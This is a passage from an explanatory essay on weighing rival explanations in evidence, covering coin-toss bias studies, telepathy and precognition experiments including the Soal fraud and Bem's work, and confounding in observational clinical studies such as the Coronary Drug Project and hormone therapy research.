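The size of the advantage therefore depends on who is tossing. The final version of the paper says that a gambler who knows the starting side would gain about $16 from 1,000 one-dollar bets, down from $19 in the earlier version. The $16 figure matches the share of all tosses that landed on the starting side, and the $19 figure is close to the cautious model's estimate for the average person. If complete beginners tossed the coin, the estimated gain would be nearer $30. Scientific American's *Scientists Destroy Illusion That Coin Toss Flips Are 50–50*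 points out that hiding the starting side removes the advantage.

### Could the tossers have done it themselves?

The participants knew the hypothesis, and nearly all of them became authors of the paper. Bartoš and colleagues call this a legitimate concern. They think deliberate influence is unlikely, given the nature of coin tossing, the videos, and how closely the result matched the prediction.

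The close match is weak evidence here because the tossers also knew the prediction. Nobody could aim for 51% by feel, but steering could produce a total near 51% without anyone aiming for it. If the people responsible for one-eighth of the tosses had managed 56% and everyone else had tossed fairly, the total would have been about 50.8%. The analysis without the four highest scorers makes a few determined cheats an unlikely explanation, but it is weaker evidence against slight, perhaps unconscious, steering by many people. The decline over time is somewhat reassuring, since a person who was learning to steer the coin should have improved, but someone who got bored with steering it would also show a decline.

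In an informal replication from outside the group, McGaw (2024) collected ten tosses from each of 820 people, and 4,171 of the 8,200 tosses (50.87%) landed with the same side up as they started. This is close to 51%, but a sample this small favours 51% over 50% by a factor of only about three. Bartoš and colleagues recommend a larger study in which the tossers don't know its purpose, which would be much more informative.

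Such a study would still not show that wobble is the cause. *Dynamical Bias in the Coin Toss* measured the wobble in a few tosses, far too few to reveal a 1% bias in how they landed. Bartoš and colleagues recorded hundreds of thousands of landings but could not measure the wobble. A careless, low toss that barely turns over would also tend to land on its starting side, with or without a tilted axis. McGaw noticed that the people with the most extreme results had visibly worse technique, which is consistent with either explanation. Slow-motion film of wobbly and steady tossers could distinguish the two explanations, though Bartoš and colleagues consider the effort excessive. For now, the same-side excess is very well supported, and wobble is the best explanation, largely because Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery predicted the direction and approximate size of the excess beforehand.

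### Thirteen doctors aiming for heads

Clark and Westerberg (2009) tested directly whether people can influence how a tossed coin lands. They recruited 13 junior doctors training in ear, nose and throat surgery in Vancouver and told them the purpose of the study several weeks in advance. The investigators demonstrated the toss and gave the doctors a couple of minutes to practise. Each doctor then tossed a coin 300 times, trying to get heads every time, while an observer wrote down the results to prevent cheating. The two with the most heads won coffee vouchers worth $20 and $10.

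All 13 doctors got more heads than tails, which would happen less than once in 8,000 attempts if the tosses were fair. For seven of them the excess was statistically significant, when we would expect fewer than one by chance. The best got 68% heads, with a 95% interval from 62% to 73%. Clark and Westerberg concluded that a coin toss is unsuitable for deciding which treatment a patient in a trial receives, because nobody can know how skilled or motivated the tosser is. They acknowledged that they did not know whether the same doctors could repeat their results.

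The study had no comparison series in which the doctors aimed for tails or didn't aim at all, and its report omits which side faced up before each toss. If the doctors always started with heads up, a clumsy toss could have produced some of the excess without any skill. Either skill or clumsiness would make the toss unfair, even with a fair coin. An ordinary wobble of the size Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery estimated can't account for 68%, but one of the tossers in Bartoš and colleagues' experiment reached 60%, possibly without trying.

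Someone who gets heads 68% of the time has about a 1 in 2,200 chance of getting 20 heads in a row. That is still improbable, but nearly 500 times as probable as with fair tosses. These doctors had also practised for only a few minutes.

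## Card-guessing and precognition experiments

In a typical card-guessing experiment, a sender looks at a card picked at random, and a subject who can't see it guesses which card it is. Experimenters can easily calculate how many correct guesses to expect by chance, but ruling out every other ordinary cause of a high score is much harder.

### Gloria Stewart's 9,410 hits

Samuel Soal, a mathematics lecturer in London, had tested more than 160 people in over 128,000 trials by 1939 and found no sign of telepathy, according to The Skeptic's Dictionary. The Skeptic's *From the archive* describes how a colleague then urged him to compare each guess with the cards just before and just after the intended one. By this measure, two people had scored well above chance. That was weak evidence, since two extra comparisons for each of 160 people give 320 opportunities for a lucky score. But Soal then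 tested both people again, and a search through old data can't explain high scores in new experiments.

One of the two was Gloria Stewart. She made 37,100 guesses, each with a 1 in 5 chance of being right. Luck would give 7,420 hits on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{37{,}100\times0.2\times0.8}\approx 77$$

She got 9,410. This is only about one extra hit in every 19 guesses, but it is 25.8 standard deviations above the average.

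Jaynes analysed these figures in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook. He first compared luck with the hypothesis that Stewart was telepathic enough to be right 25.36% of the time, the rate she actually achieved. The Bayes factor is

$$\left(\frac{0.2536}{0.2}\right)^{9{,}410}\left(\frac{0.7464}{0.8}\right)^{27{,}690}\approx 10^{136}$$

(The usual bell-curve approximation would exaggerate this by a factor of about 300 million, because it is unreliable so far from the average.) Jaynes put his prior probability for extrasensory perception, or ESP, at 1 in 10 billion. If luck and telepathy were the only possibilities, he should still have ended up with odds of about $10^{126}$ to 1 in favour of telepathy.

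### Adding deception to the list

Jaynes did not accept this conclusion, because the calculation leaves out obvious explanations. The records might contain mistakes. Stewart might have tricked the experimenters for fun, using a small mirror they did not notice. Soal might have left out the days when she did badly, or invented the whole experiment. Jaynes called all of these "deception", whether or not anyone intended to deceive, so the term covers biased procedures as well as tampering.

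Let $P_T$ and $P_C$ be the priors of telepathy and chance, and let $P_1, P_2, \dots, P_k$ be the priors of the various forms of deception. Let $L_T$, $L_C$ and $L_i$ be the corresponding likelihoods. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(\text{telepathy}\mid E)=\frac{P_T L_T}{P_T L_T+P_C L_C+\sum_i P_i L_i}$$

This is close to 1 only if the other terms in the denominator are much smaller than the first:

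$$P_C L_C+\sum_i P_i L_i \ll P_T L_T$$

The chance term is negligible, because $L_C$ is about $10^{136}$ times smaller than $L_T$. Jaynes also assumed that deception could produce the reported score about as easily as real telepathy could, which makes every $L_i$ roughly equal to $L_T$. The likelihoods then cancel, leaving

$$\sum_i P_i \ll P_T$$

The combined prior for deception must therefore be lower than the prior for telepathy for the report to make telepathy more likely than not, and far lower to make it nearly certain. Jaynes thought there were perhaps 100 forms of deception worth considering, each more probable than telepathy, so for him the combined prior for deception was far higher.

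The assumption that deception and telepathy were equally likely to produce a score like Stewart's is rough, since a cheat might have aimed for a more spectacular score. But even if deception were 1,000 times less likely to produce such a score, the condition would relax only by a factor of 1,000.

Longer runs don't help. Suppose telepathy has Jaynes's prior of 1 in 10 billion, deception has an assumed prior of 1 in 1,000, and Stewart's hit rate stays the same throughout:

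| Guesses | Luck | Deception | Telepathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 500 | 94% | 6% | 1 in 155 million |
| 1,000 | 17% | 83% | 1 in 12 million |
| 2,000 | 0.004% | 99.996% | 1 in 10 million |
| 37,100 | almost 0 | 99.99999% | 1 in 10 million |

As with the performer's coin, when luck becomes less probable, deception becomes more probable by almost the same amount. The $1/e$ ceiling means that the probability of telepathy can increase by a factor of at most 1,000.

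Jaynes went further and claimed that sensational data have the "opposite effect" to the one ESP researchers want. He quoted the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote that recounting miracles reduces belief in them. The table doesn't support this claim, because telepathy ends up more probable than it began. Its probability would fall only if the reported score were more likely under deception than under telepathy, as with the performer's 60% claim.

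Jaynes had himself faced disbelief after he and G. L. Bretthorst developed a method of analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude over the standard one. He thought colleagues would have believed a 50% improvement at once, but they initially doubted the larger claim. He and Bretthorst won them over partly by giving away the computer programs, so that doubters could try the method on data they chose.

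### The dispute over presuming fraud

In 1955 George Price argued in the journal *Science* that ESP was incompatible with modern science, and that fraud was a more credible explanation of the experimental results. He appealed to the philosopher David Hume, who held that we should not believe testimony of a miracle unless its falsehood would be even more miraculous.

Meehl and Scriven (1956), in *Compatibility of Science and ESP*, replied that Price's argument depended on two premises, that ESP conflicts with modern science and that modern science is complete and correct, and they rejected both. Price had listed eight conflicts, and they thought seven were unjustified. For example, he objected that distance does not weaken ESP. They answered that nobody knows how strong a signal ESP needs, so distance might weaken the signal greatly without stopping ESP from working. The eighth was precognition,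 or knowledge of future events, which they agreed does not fit the kinds of explanation used in physics. But they saw no reason why a discovery in psychology must fit them. They compared Price to someone who called the physicists Michelson and Morley liars because their results contradicted the accepted theory of the day.

They also called the accusation irresponsible, because Price admitted he had not tried to verify it and because any result might be fraudulent, however many people witnessed it.

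Meehl and Scriven were right that the laws of physics can't show that a particular experimenter cheated. But Jaynes's condition for doubting the report doesn't depend on either of Price's premises. A reader who thinks telepathy is compatible with physics might give it a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and deception a prior of 1 in 100. After Stewart's results, that reader should still give telepathy a probability of no more than about 9%. Because "deception" includes honest mistakes, a reader can remain unconvinced without accusing anyone of cheating.

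Price had suggested better experiments, with mechanical safeguards and a jury of sceptics. Meehl and Scriven thought the jury pointless, because by Price's own reasoning we should sooner believe that the jurors were lying than accept a positive result. This is a good objection to anyone who would blame fraud whatever the precautions, but not to Jaynes, since a dozen hostile jurors are less likely to join in a fraud than a single enthusiastic experimenter is to commit one.

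Sensible doubt can still lead people to reject a true report, as Jaynes illustrates with meteorites. When Laplace was young, educated people dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky as folklore, because such falls were rarely observed and seemed absurd to anyone who knew the laws of mechanics. In 1803 a fall at L'Aigle in France left fragments that Jean-Baptiste Biot and other scientists studied, and educated people, including Laplace, changed their minds. Deception became less probable than falling stones only once the doubters had physical evidence they could examine for themselves.

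### How Markwick found the altered data

Psi Encyclopedia's *Betty Markwick* describes how Markwick, a statistician working with the psychical researcher D. J. West, used a computer to examine the data sheets of Soal, who died in 1975. The sheets listed the random digits that determined the target cards. Markwick found that some strings of digits were repeated, and that some of the repeats contained extra digits, which tended to coincide with hits. Anyone who already knew a guess could create a hit by inserting a matching digit into the list of targets.

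She published her analysis in 1978. Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal* describes the case as the most serious fraud in the history of parapsychology, the study of telepathy and similar claims. Telepathy would not put extra digits into a target list, so their presence can distinguish tampering from telepathy in a way that no number of hits could.

According to the Society for Psychical Research's *Dr Soal*, the score sheets that Markwick re-examined came from the tests of Basil Shackleton, the other person Soal had picked out in 1939. They don't directly show that anyone altered Stewart's sheets, but they greatly increase the probability of deception in her case too. If that probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the highest probability that telepathy can reach on Jaynes's prior falls from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion.

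### Bem's nine experiments

Later researchers let computers choose the targets and record the guesses, which made it harder to alter a score sheet by hand, but the researchers could still choose which experiments to report.

*Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) described nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, and eight of the experiments gave statistically significant evidence of precognition. Daryl Bem, a social psychologist at Cornell University, tested familiar psychological effects with the order of events reversed. In two of the experiments, students saw 48 words, wrote down as many as they could remember, and only then practised a random half of the list. They had apparently remembered more of the words they later practised than of the other words.

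In the first experiment, 100 students each chose 36 times between two curtains on a screen, trying to find the one with a picture behind it. The computer decided where to put the picture only after each choice. Students found erotic pictures in 53.1% of 1,560 attempts and other pictures 49.8% of the time. Bem pointed out that the two kinds were mixed at random, so a faulty random number generator should have affected both.

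Luck is a poor explanation of the nine experiments taken together. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack counts ten main tests in them, nine of which were significant at the 0.05 level. In *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (Replication Index, 2018), he puts the probability of this happening by chance at about 1 in 54 billion. But that calculation assumes that Bem planned each test in advance and reported every experiment he started.

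Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011), in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, argued that Bem's analysis was partly exploratory, meaning that he chose some comparisons after seeing the data, and that his one-sided p-values might overstate the evidence. In a Bayesian reanalysis, they found the evidence "weak to nonexistent". Bem, Utts and Johnson (2011), in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, replied with their own Bayesian analysis, using a prior under which small effects were more likely than large ones.

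The choice of prior for the hit rate affects how strongly the first experiment supports precognition, but not enough to make the evidence convincing. If precognition could equally well produce any hit rate from 50% to 100%, the erotic-picture results favour it over chance by only about 1.2 to 1. With the prior that Bem and his co-authors proposed, the ratio is about 3.5 to 1. Someone who starts from Jaynes's prior probability of 1 in 10 billion would still consider precognition extremely unlikely in either case.

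### Experiments that began too well

Selective reporting is a more serious rival explanation, though its simplest form is hard to believe here. Schimmack estimates that Bem would have needed about 180 experiments, 18,000 participants and $90,000 in payments to get nine significant results by luck and hide the rest. Bem could also have kept checking his results and stopped as soon as they were significant, but when Schimmack simulated this with 50 to 200 participants per experiment, only 30% of attempts reached significance.

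Schimmack then obtained Bem's original data and split each experiment by the order in which people took part. Eight of the ten tests were significant among the first 50 participants. None of the nine tests available for the next 50 was significant, although all nine results were still in the direction Bem predicted. A constant effect should produce significant results about equally often in both groups, and there is no obvious reason why precognition should be weaker in later participants.

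Schimmack suggests that Bem started many small experiments, dropped those that began badly and continued those that began well. The lucky starts would then be enough to make the full results significant, with far fewer participants than if Bem had also finished the ones he dropped. Bem told the journalist Daniel Engber that he would abandon an experiment that "just wasn't going anywhere" and restart it with changes, and that he had not kept close track of what he discarded. These remarks support Schimmack's explanation but do not establish how many experiments Bem dropped. If Schimmack is right, Bem followed a biased procedure, but he could have believed that each change of method was an improvement.

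Other researchers had trouble repeating the results. FORRT's *Feeling the future*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists eight attempts, of which seven failed and one gave mixed results. Ritchie, Wiseman and French ran three of the word-recall experiments with 150 people in total and found no effect. Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting the Past*, ran seven with 3,289 people and also found no effect. They did not look at any data until each experiment had ended, which prevented the kind of selection that Schimmack describes. They also had 69 of their participants practise before the memory test, to check that people recruited online paid enough attention to benefit from it.

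Failed replications don't show what went wrong in the original experiments, and believers in precognition could point to positive results elsewhere. A meta-analysis that Bem and others published in 2016 combined 14 studies similar to his first experiment, with 863 participants in all, and found a small overall effect. If researchers had left unsuccessful results out of the individual studies, combining those studies would not remove the bias.

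### The Transparent Psi Project

Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, tried to resolve the dispute by having both sides agree on an experiment beforehand. They recruited a panel of 15 researchers who favoured the ESP interpretation of Bem's results and 14 who opposed it. *The Transparent Psi Project* (2023), the paper's supplement, lists Bem as a panel member. After two rounds of criticism and revision, both camps rated the design highly for quality and for protection against questionable research practices.

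The project repeated Bem's first experiment with safeguards against specific rivals:

| Rival explanation | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Someone changes the software or the data | The software ran on a central server, and results went straight to a public archive that kept every version |
| Researchers hide bad sessions | Every completed guess about an erotic picture counted, even if the participant quit early |
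| Researchers stop at a lucky moment | They could stop only at five points fixed in advance |
| Researchers choose a favourable analysis | They registered the analysis beforehand, and four tests had to agree |
| Experimenters depart from the instructions | They followed checklists and submitted videos of practice sessions, which outside auditors also reviewed |

Ten laboratories in nine countries tested 2,115 people, who made 37,836 guesses about erotic pictures. The guesses were right 49.89% of the time, about 42 hits short of half. At Bem's rate of 53.1%, there should have been more than 1,100 hits above half. In one of the planned analyses, the results were 72 times as probable under chance as under precognition.

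The auditors found no substantial threat to the results, although the server had been overwriting its log of who accessed it. Kekecs and colleagues also looked for an effect that the overall results could hide, because some parapsychologists believe that people with positive and negative powers can cancel each other out. If that had happened here, people who did well on their odd-numbered trials should also have done well on their even-numbered ones, but the correlation was only 0.026 and could easily have been due to chance.

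An extremely small effect could have escaped notice. In simulations with a true hit rate of 50.2%, the project would have wrongly supported chance 70% of the time. Andrew Gelman declined to take part and argued that tiny effects that vary from day to day would not be very interesting (Gelman, 2017). He also called ESP one of the few things people study whose effect "really could be zero". This makes ESP an exception to Paul Meehl's complaint that the chance hypothesis is almost always false in psychology. Zoltan Kekecs, who led the project, replied that this was why he found ESP worth testing, since a field that can produce many positive results about something that doesn't exist must have faulty methods.

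### What a positive result would have supported

If the hit rate had been 53%, the safeguards would have made selective reporting and tampering much less credible explanations, and the theory that known biases explain all such findings would have failed an important test. Precognition could have explained the extra hits, but so could an undetected flaw in the software.

Even someone who already believed in ESP could not have been sure that an above-chance score was due to precognition. The computer used a formula to generate its random numbers, so its internal state already determined the next one. *The Transparent Psi Project* acknowledges that participants might therefore have used clairvoyance, sensing something already present in the machine, and says that the project did not aim to establish precognition or any mechanism behind ESP.

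If the prior probability of precognition was 1 in 10 billion, then by Jaynes's standard, safeguards that cut the combined probability of deception and error to 1 in a million would still have left odds of 10,000 to 1 against precognition.

A later project came close to testing this. Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, used almost the same procedure online with 26,483 people. They also ran the experiment without people, letting a second random number generator make the guesses, to see whether the software itself produced hits or misses. The main results for erotic pictures were:

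| Study | Guesses | Hit rate | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37,836 | 49.48% | 0.042 |
| 2 | 127,000 | 49.65% | 0.013 |
| 3 | 217,800 | 50.07% | 0.496 |

The first study did not find the excess of hits that Bem had reported, but the researchers noticed slightly fewer hits than expected by chance. They registered a second study to test for a departure from chance in either direction, and the shortage appeared again. The runs without people showed nothing unusual, so a biased program was an unlikely explanation. If the researchers had stopped there, they could have reported a strange finding, a successful replication and a check against an obvious technical fault. Instead they ran a third, larger study, and the shortage disappeared.

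The first study also included a separate group of 37,836 guesses in sessions where half the trials never showed a picture. With these added, the overall hit rate is 49.89%, and chance would produce a departure at least that large about one time in six. Walleczek and colleagues think a false positive is the more plausible explanation of the second study, but say they have not identified its source. They warn that excluding known errors is not enough to show that an anomaly comes from a psychic power.

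Defenders of ESP could say that participants in the second study used precognition to avoid the erotic pictures, or that the experimenters' own powers interfered with the third. *The Transparent Psi Project* concedes that no experiment could fully control for such powers. But if ESP can produce more hits than expected by chance, fewer, or the same number, it doesn't make any of these results much more probable than chance does. Bem's original claim was easier to test because it predicted an excess of hits on erotic pictures, which none of these four large studies found.

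## Observational clinical studies

In an observational clinical study, patients and their doctors decide who takes a treatment. Whatever influences that decision may also affect how long the patients live. The best-known warning about this comes from a randomized trial.

The Coronary Drug Project recruited American men who had survived a heart attack. The investigators randomly allocated 1,103 of them to clofibrate, a drug that alters the fats in the blood, and 2,789 to a placebo. Murray and Hernán (2016), in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, give the five-year mortality as 20.0% with clofibrate and 20.9% with placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce. But many of the men had not taken their capsules. According to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, about a third of each group took less than 80% of them.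 Perhaps clofibrate worked for the men who swallowed it. James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* gives the figures:

| Share of capsules taken | Five-year mortality, clofibrate | Five-year mortality, placebo |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 15.0% | 15.1% |
| Less than 80% | 24.6% | 28.2% |

The mortality gap between patients who took their capsules properly and those who didn't is larger in the placebo column than in the clofibrate column. Neither the drug nor luck can explain the placebo gap, since those capsules contained no drug and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a trillion trials. The clofibrate column alone could therefore mislead a reader into concluding that taking the drug properly cuts mortality by more than a third.

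The trial assigned capsules to the men at random, but each man chose whether to keep taking them. A comparison of men who took their capsules with men who didn't is therefore observational, even inside a randomised trial. The men who stopped may have been sicker, more depressed or more careless about their health, and any of these could have shortened their lives.

If clofibrate were the reason that men who took it faithfully outlived those who didn't, the survival gap should have been smaller or absent in the placebo group. It was no smaller, so the gap in the clofibrate group is about as probable if the drug is useless as if it works, and doesn't support the drug. This doesn't prove that clofibrate is useless, because the evidence on that question comes from comparing everyone assigned clofibrate with everyone assigned the placebo.

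The same pattern appeared in a trial of aspirin after heart attacks. The James Lind Library commentary reports that 22.0% of the men and women who took their placebo poorly died, compared with 5.1% of those who took it well. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* describes another trial, in which women who took less than 80% of their placebo tablets had 1.56 times the death rate of the other women on placebo and twice the rate of hip fractures. It also cites a study that linked taking medication reliably with fewer car and workplace accidents, which few medicines could prevent.

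### Adjusting for what happened after the trial began

If sicker men were more likely to stop taking their capsules, a statistician could try to compare men who were equally sick. In 1980 the Coronary Drug Project's investigators adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded when the men joined, including previous heart attacks, blood pressure and smoking. The gap in the placebo group shrank only from 13.1 to 9.4 percentage points. Many researchers took this as proof that such adjustments can't be trusted, because few studies collect better data.

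Murray and Hernán reanalysed the placebo group with methods that did not exist in 1980. They made two important changes.

Clinic staff checked each man's capsules every four months. If he missed a visit, the original analysis recorded that he had taken none. But men who missed a visit were 1.8 times as likely to die soon afterwards, so this rule tended to record dying men as not having taken their capsules, whether or not they had. Murray and Hernán instead carried forward the figure from the previous visit, and stopped following anyone who missed three visits in a row.

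The other change was to adjust for illnesses that developed during the trial, such as heart failure and angina. A man who was healthy at the start might fall ill in the third year, stop taking his capsules and die in the fourth. Data from the first year wouldn't show the connection. Murray and Hernán therefore gave the men different weights. If a quarter of the men who develop heart failure keep taking their capsules, each of those men counts four times, to stand in for himself and three similar men who stopped, and each man who stopped counts 1⅓ times. In the weighted data, heart failure is equally common among those who took their capsules and those who didn't, so it can no longer create a difference between them.

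| Analysis of the placebo group | Gap in five-year mortality, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 1980, adjusted for characteristics at the start | 9.4 |
| 2016, unadjusted, with the new rule for missed visits | 11.0 (6.5 to 15.6) |
| 2016, adjusted for characteristics at the start | 7.0 (2.7 to 11.2) |
| 2016, adjusted for later illness as well | 2.5 (−2.1 to 7.0) |
| 2016, adjusted for later illness, with the old rule for missed visits | 7.6 (2.0 to 13.1) |

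The last two rows differ only in what the analysts assumed about the missed visits. With the old rule the gap remains at 7.6 points, so the better adjustment wouldn't have been enough by itself.

The 2.5-point estimate depends on three auxiliary assumptions. The trial must have recorded, accurately enough, everything that affected both whether a man took his capsules and whether he died. The equations used to calculate the weights must be roughly right. Finally, taking a placebo must not affect mortality, which is a reasonable assumption, though the same assumption about pain would be doubtful.

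Two years later, Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, used a more natural definition of adherence and took account of when each man died. Their estimates range from −0.7 to 4.5 points, depending on the model. These are close to zero, but the interval around the main estimate runs from about −12 to 13, so the study can't exclude even the gap that remained in the 1980 analysis.

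Murray and Hernán also knew the right answer beforehand, which researchers rarely do. A placebo shouldn't prevent deaths, so a gap of zero would indicate that the adjustment had worked. With a real drug, an analyst who adjusts a gap from 9 points to 2.5 can't tell whether the remainder is the drug's effect or unmeasured confounding. The reanalysis is good evidence that later illness and missed visits explain much of the placebo gap, but weaker evidence that the same methods would give the right answer when nobody knows it beforehand.

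### Nurses, hormones and heart disease

For hormone therapy after the menopause, researchers had a large observational study first and a large randomised trial later, and the two disagreed.

The Nurses' Health Study has followed American nurses since 1976 with questionnaires every two years. In 2000 Francine Grodstein and colleagues reported on 70,533 postmenopausal participants. The rate of major coronary heart disease among women currently taking hormones was 0.61 times the rate among those who had never taken them (95% interval 0.52 to 0.71), after adjustment for age, smoking, weight and other risk factors.

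The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to oestrogen plus a progestogen or to a placebo. Its final analysis of heart disease, in 2003, found 188 cases with hormones and 147 with placebo, for a hazard ratio of 1.24 (1.00 to 1.54). A hazard ratio compares the rates at which two groups have an event, so the hormones appeared to raise the rate of heart disease by about a quarter instead of lowering it by two-fifths. A parallel trial of oestrogen alone, in women who had had a hysterectomy, found a ratio of 0.95 (0.79 to 1.16).

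Confounding was the obvious explanation. Nurses who chose hormones tended to be leaner and to look after themselves, and women who take any medicine for years resemble the men who kept taking their placebo. But healthier living should also have protected the nurses on hormones against strokes, and it apparently didn't, since Grodstein and colleagues found more strokes among women taking the common doses of oestrogen, as the trial later did. A confounder would therefore have to affect heart disease much more than stroke. That is possible, but a generally healthy lifestyle would not have that effect.

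The two groups also started hormones at different ages. Most of the nurses began around the menopause, whereas the women in the trial were 63 on average, and many were more than ten years past menopause. Oestrogen might slow the early build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries but be dangerous once they are established.

The nurses' study could also miss early harm from hormones because of how it counted users. In the trial, the risk of heart disease was highest in the first year, with a hazard ratio of 1.81. If a nurse started hormones and had a fatal heart attack before the next questionnaire, the study would have recorded her as a non-user. The "current users" were therefore mostly women who had already survived the dangerous first months.

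Hernán and colleagues tested these explanations in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (2008). Using the nurses' data, they compared women who had just started hormones with similar women who had not, following both groups from that point, as in a trial.

| Comparison | Hazard ratio for heart disease (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Nurses, current users against never-users | 0.61 (0.52 to 0.71) |
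| Nurses, starters against non-starters, whole follow-up | 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) |
| Nurses, starters, first two years | 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) |
| Nurses, starters within ten years of the menopause | 0.84 (0.61 to 1.14) |
| Nurses, later starters | 1.12 (0.84 to 1.48) |
| Women's Health Initiative, oestrogen plus progestogen | 1.24 (1.00 to 1.54) |

Most of the apparent benefit disappeared without anyone measuring a new confounder. Hernán and colleagues concluded that time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the disagreement between the studies. That seems right, although the intervals are wide enough to allow some confounding as well. Whether hormones protect women who start early is a separate question.

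The trial's own data point weakly in that direction. In 2007 Jacques Rossouw and colleagues combined the two hormone trials and found a hazard ratio of 0.76 for women less than ten years past the menopause, but the confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 1.16. For women at least 20 years past it, the ratio was 1.28 (1.03 to 1.58). The trend across these groups was statistically significant, but the trend across age groups in the same women was not.

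In 2025 Rossouw and colleagues looked at women in the trials with troublesome hot flushes, the usual reason for taking hormones. Among those in their fifties, the ratios for cardiovascular disease were about 0.85 for both treatments, with intervals that easily included no effect. For women in their seventies, they were 1.95 with oestrogen alone and 3.22 with the combination. That November, the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it was removing the most prominent warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from hormone products. The government suggested in its announcement that women who start early may cut their risk of cardiovascular disease by as much as half. The trials support different advice for women of 52 and 72, but they don't establish a benefit of that size. As of late 2026, nobody has run a placebo-controlled trial in newly menopausal women that is large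 enough to measure the effect on heart attacks.

### How strong a confounder would have to be

Instead of arguing about whether an unmeasured confounder exists, researchers can work out how strong it would have to be to produce the result.

The statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues used this argument in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959). R. A. Fisher had suggested that some people might have genes that make them both want to smoke and prone to lung cancer. Cigarette smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. Suppose smoking is harmless, and a hidden trait multiplies the risk by $k$. If a fraction $p_1$ of smokers and a smaller fraction $p_0$ of non-smokers have the trait, the risk ratio between smokers and non-smokers is

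$$RR=\frac{1+p_1(k-1)}{1+p_0(k-1)}$$

However large $k$ is, the ratio can't exceed $p_1/p_0$, so the trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 12% of non-smokers had it, 108% of smokers would need to have it, which is impossible. The ratio also can't exceed $k$, so the trait must multiply the risk of cancer at least ninefold.

Both requirements are minimums, and a trait that barely met one would have to far exceed the other. If the trait raised the risk twentyfold and 5% of non-smokers had it, 87% of smokers would need to have it. A gene with effects that large should have been easy to notice, and nobody could identify one, though Cornfield's argument doesn't rule out its existence.

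VanderWeele and Ding turned the argument into a single number in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (2017). Let $m$ be the ratio $p_1/p_0$. The largest risk ratio that the trait can produce is

$$\frac{mk}{m+k-1}$$

which happens when everyone in the higher-risk group has it. The *E-value* is the answer to the question of how large $m$ and $k$ must be if they are equal. Setting both to $E$ gives $E^2/(2E-1)=RR$, and solving for $E$ gives

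$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

For smoking, with a risk ratio of 9, the E-value is about 17.5. For the Coronary Drug Project's placebo group, the risk ratio is 28.2/15.1, or about 1.87, so

$$E=1.87+\sqrt{1.87\times0.87}\approx3.1$$

To produce the whole gap, a single confounder would have to be at least 3.1 times as common among the men who neglected their capsules as among the others, and multiply the risk of death by at least 3.1, though either figure could be lower if the other were higher. A confounder at these minimums would be enough only if every man who neglected his capsules had it. If 30% of them had it, and just under 10% of the others, the risk ratio would be only about 1.36.

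The capsules were a placebo, which doesn't save lives, so the gap in mortality must have come from something else. Yet the E-value was 3.1, and it is still 2.5 after the 1980 adjustment for 40 characteristics. In a study of a real drug, an E-value of 3.1 might well have seemed reassuring, because few single characteristics are that strongly related both to taking capsules and to dying.

The E-value measures how strong confounding would have to be to explain away an association, not how strong it actually is. Several ordinary differences, such as heart failure, depression and smoking, can together explain an association that none of them could explain alone. The E-value also doesn't cover biases other than confounding. Part of the placebo gap came from a biased rule for handling missed visits. The nurses' ratio of 0.61 has an E-value of 2.7 (after inverting it to 1.64), but much of the apparent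 benefit seems to have come from the way the study counted users.

John Ioannidis and colleagues objected in 2019 that researchers can report an E-value without considering any actual confounder. Since the formula uses only the risk ratio, two studies with the same ratio get the same E-value, even if one measured confounders carefully and the other ignored them. The E-value is useful when researchers can compare it with what they know about the likely confounders, as Cornfield did.

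### Deaths before the influenza season

Another way to detect confounding is to look for an effect where the treatment can't have one. Epidemiologists call this a *negative control*. The placebo group of the Coronary Drug Project accidentally served as one, because it showed how large a gap could appear even with an ineffective treatment.

Lisa Jackson and colleagues designed one deliberately in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006). Many observational studies had found that vaccinated old people were about half as likely to die in winter as unvaccinated ones. That was suspicious, because influenza causes less than a tenth of winter deaths among the old, and a vaccine can't prevent more influenza deaths than there are. Jackson and colleagues took the records of 72,527 people aged 65 or over in Washington State and compared death rates in three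 periods:

| Period | Death rate of vaccinated relative to unvaccinated (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Before the influenza season | 0.39 (0.33 to 0.47) |
| During the season | 0.56 (0.52 to 0.61) |
| After the season | 0.74 (0.67 to 0.80) |

The vaccine seemed to work best when almost no influenza was circulating. A likely reason is that people close to death often don't get vaccinated. As they die over the following weeks, the remaining unvaccinated people are healthier on average, so the difference between the groups fades as the winter goes on. Adjusting for diagnoses in the medical records made the bias worse, moving the ratios further from 1, so the records evidently didn't capture the relevant frailty.

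The autumn deaths show that the usual estimates are badly biased, but not how well the vaccine works. Dividing the winter figure by the autumn one (0.56 / 0.39) gives about 1.4, which would mean that vaccination increases winter deaths by about 40%. This calculation corrects for the bias only if the bias is the same in both periods, and the third row suggests that it isn't.

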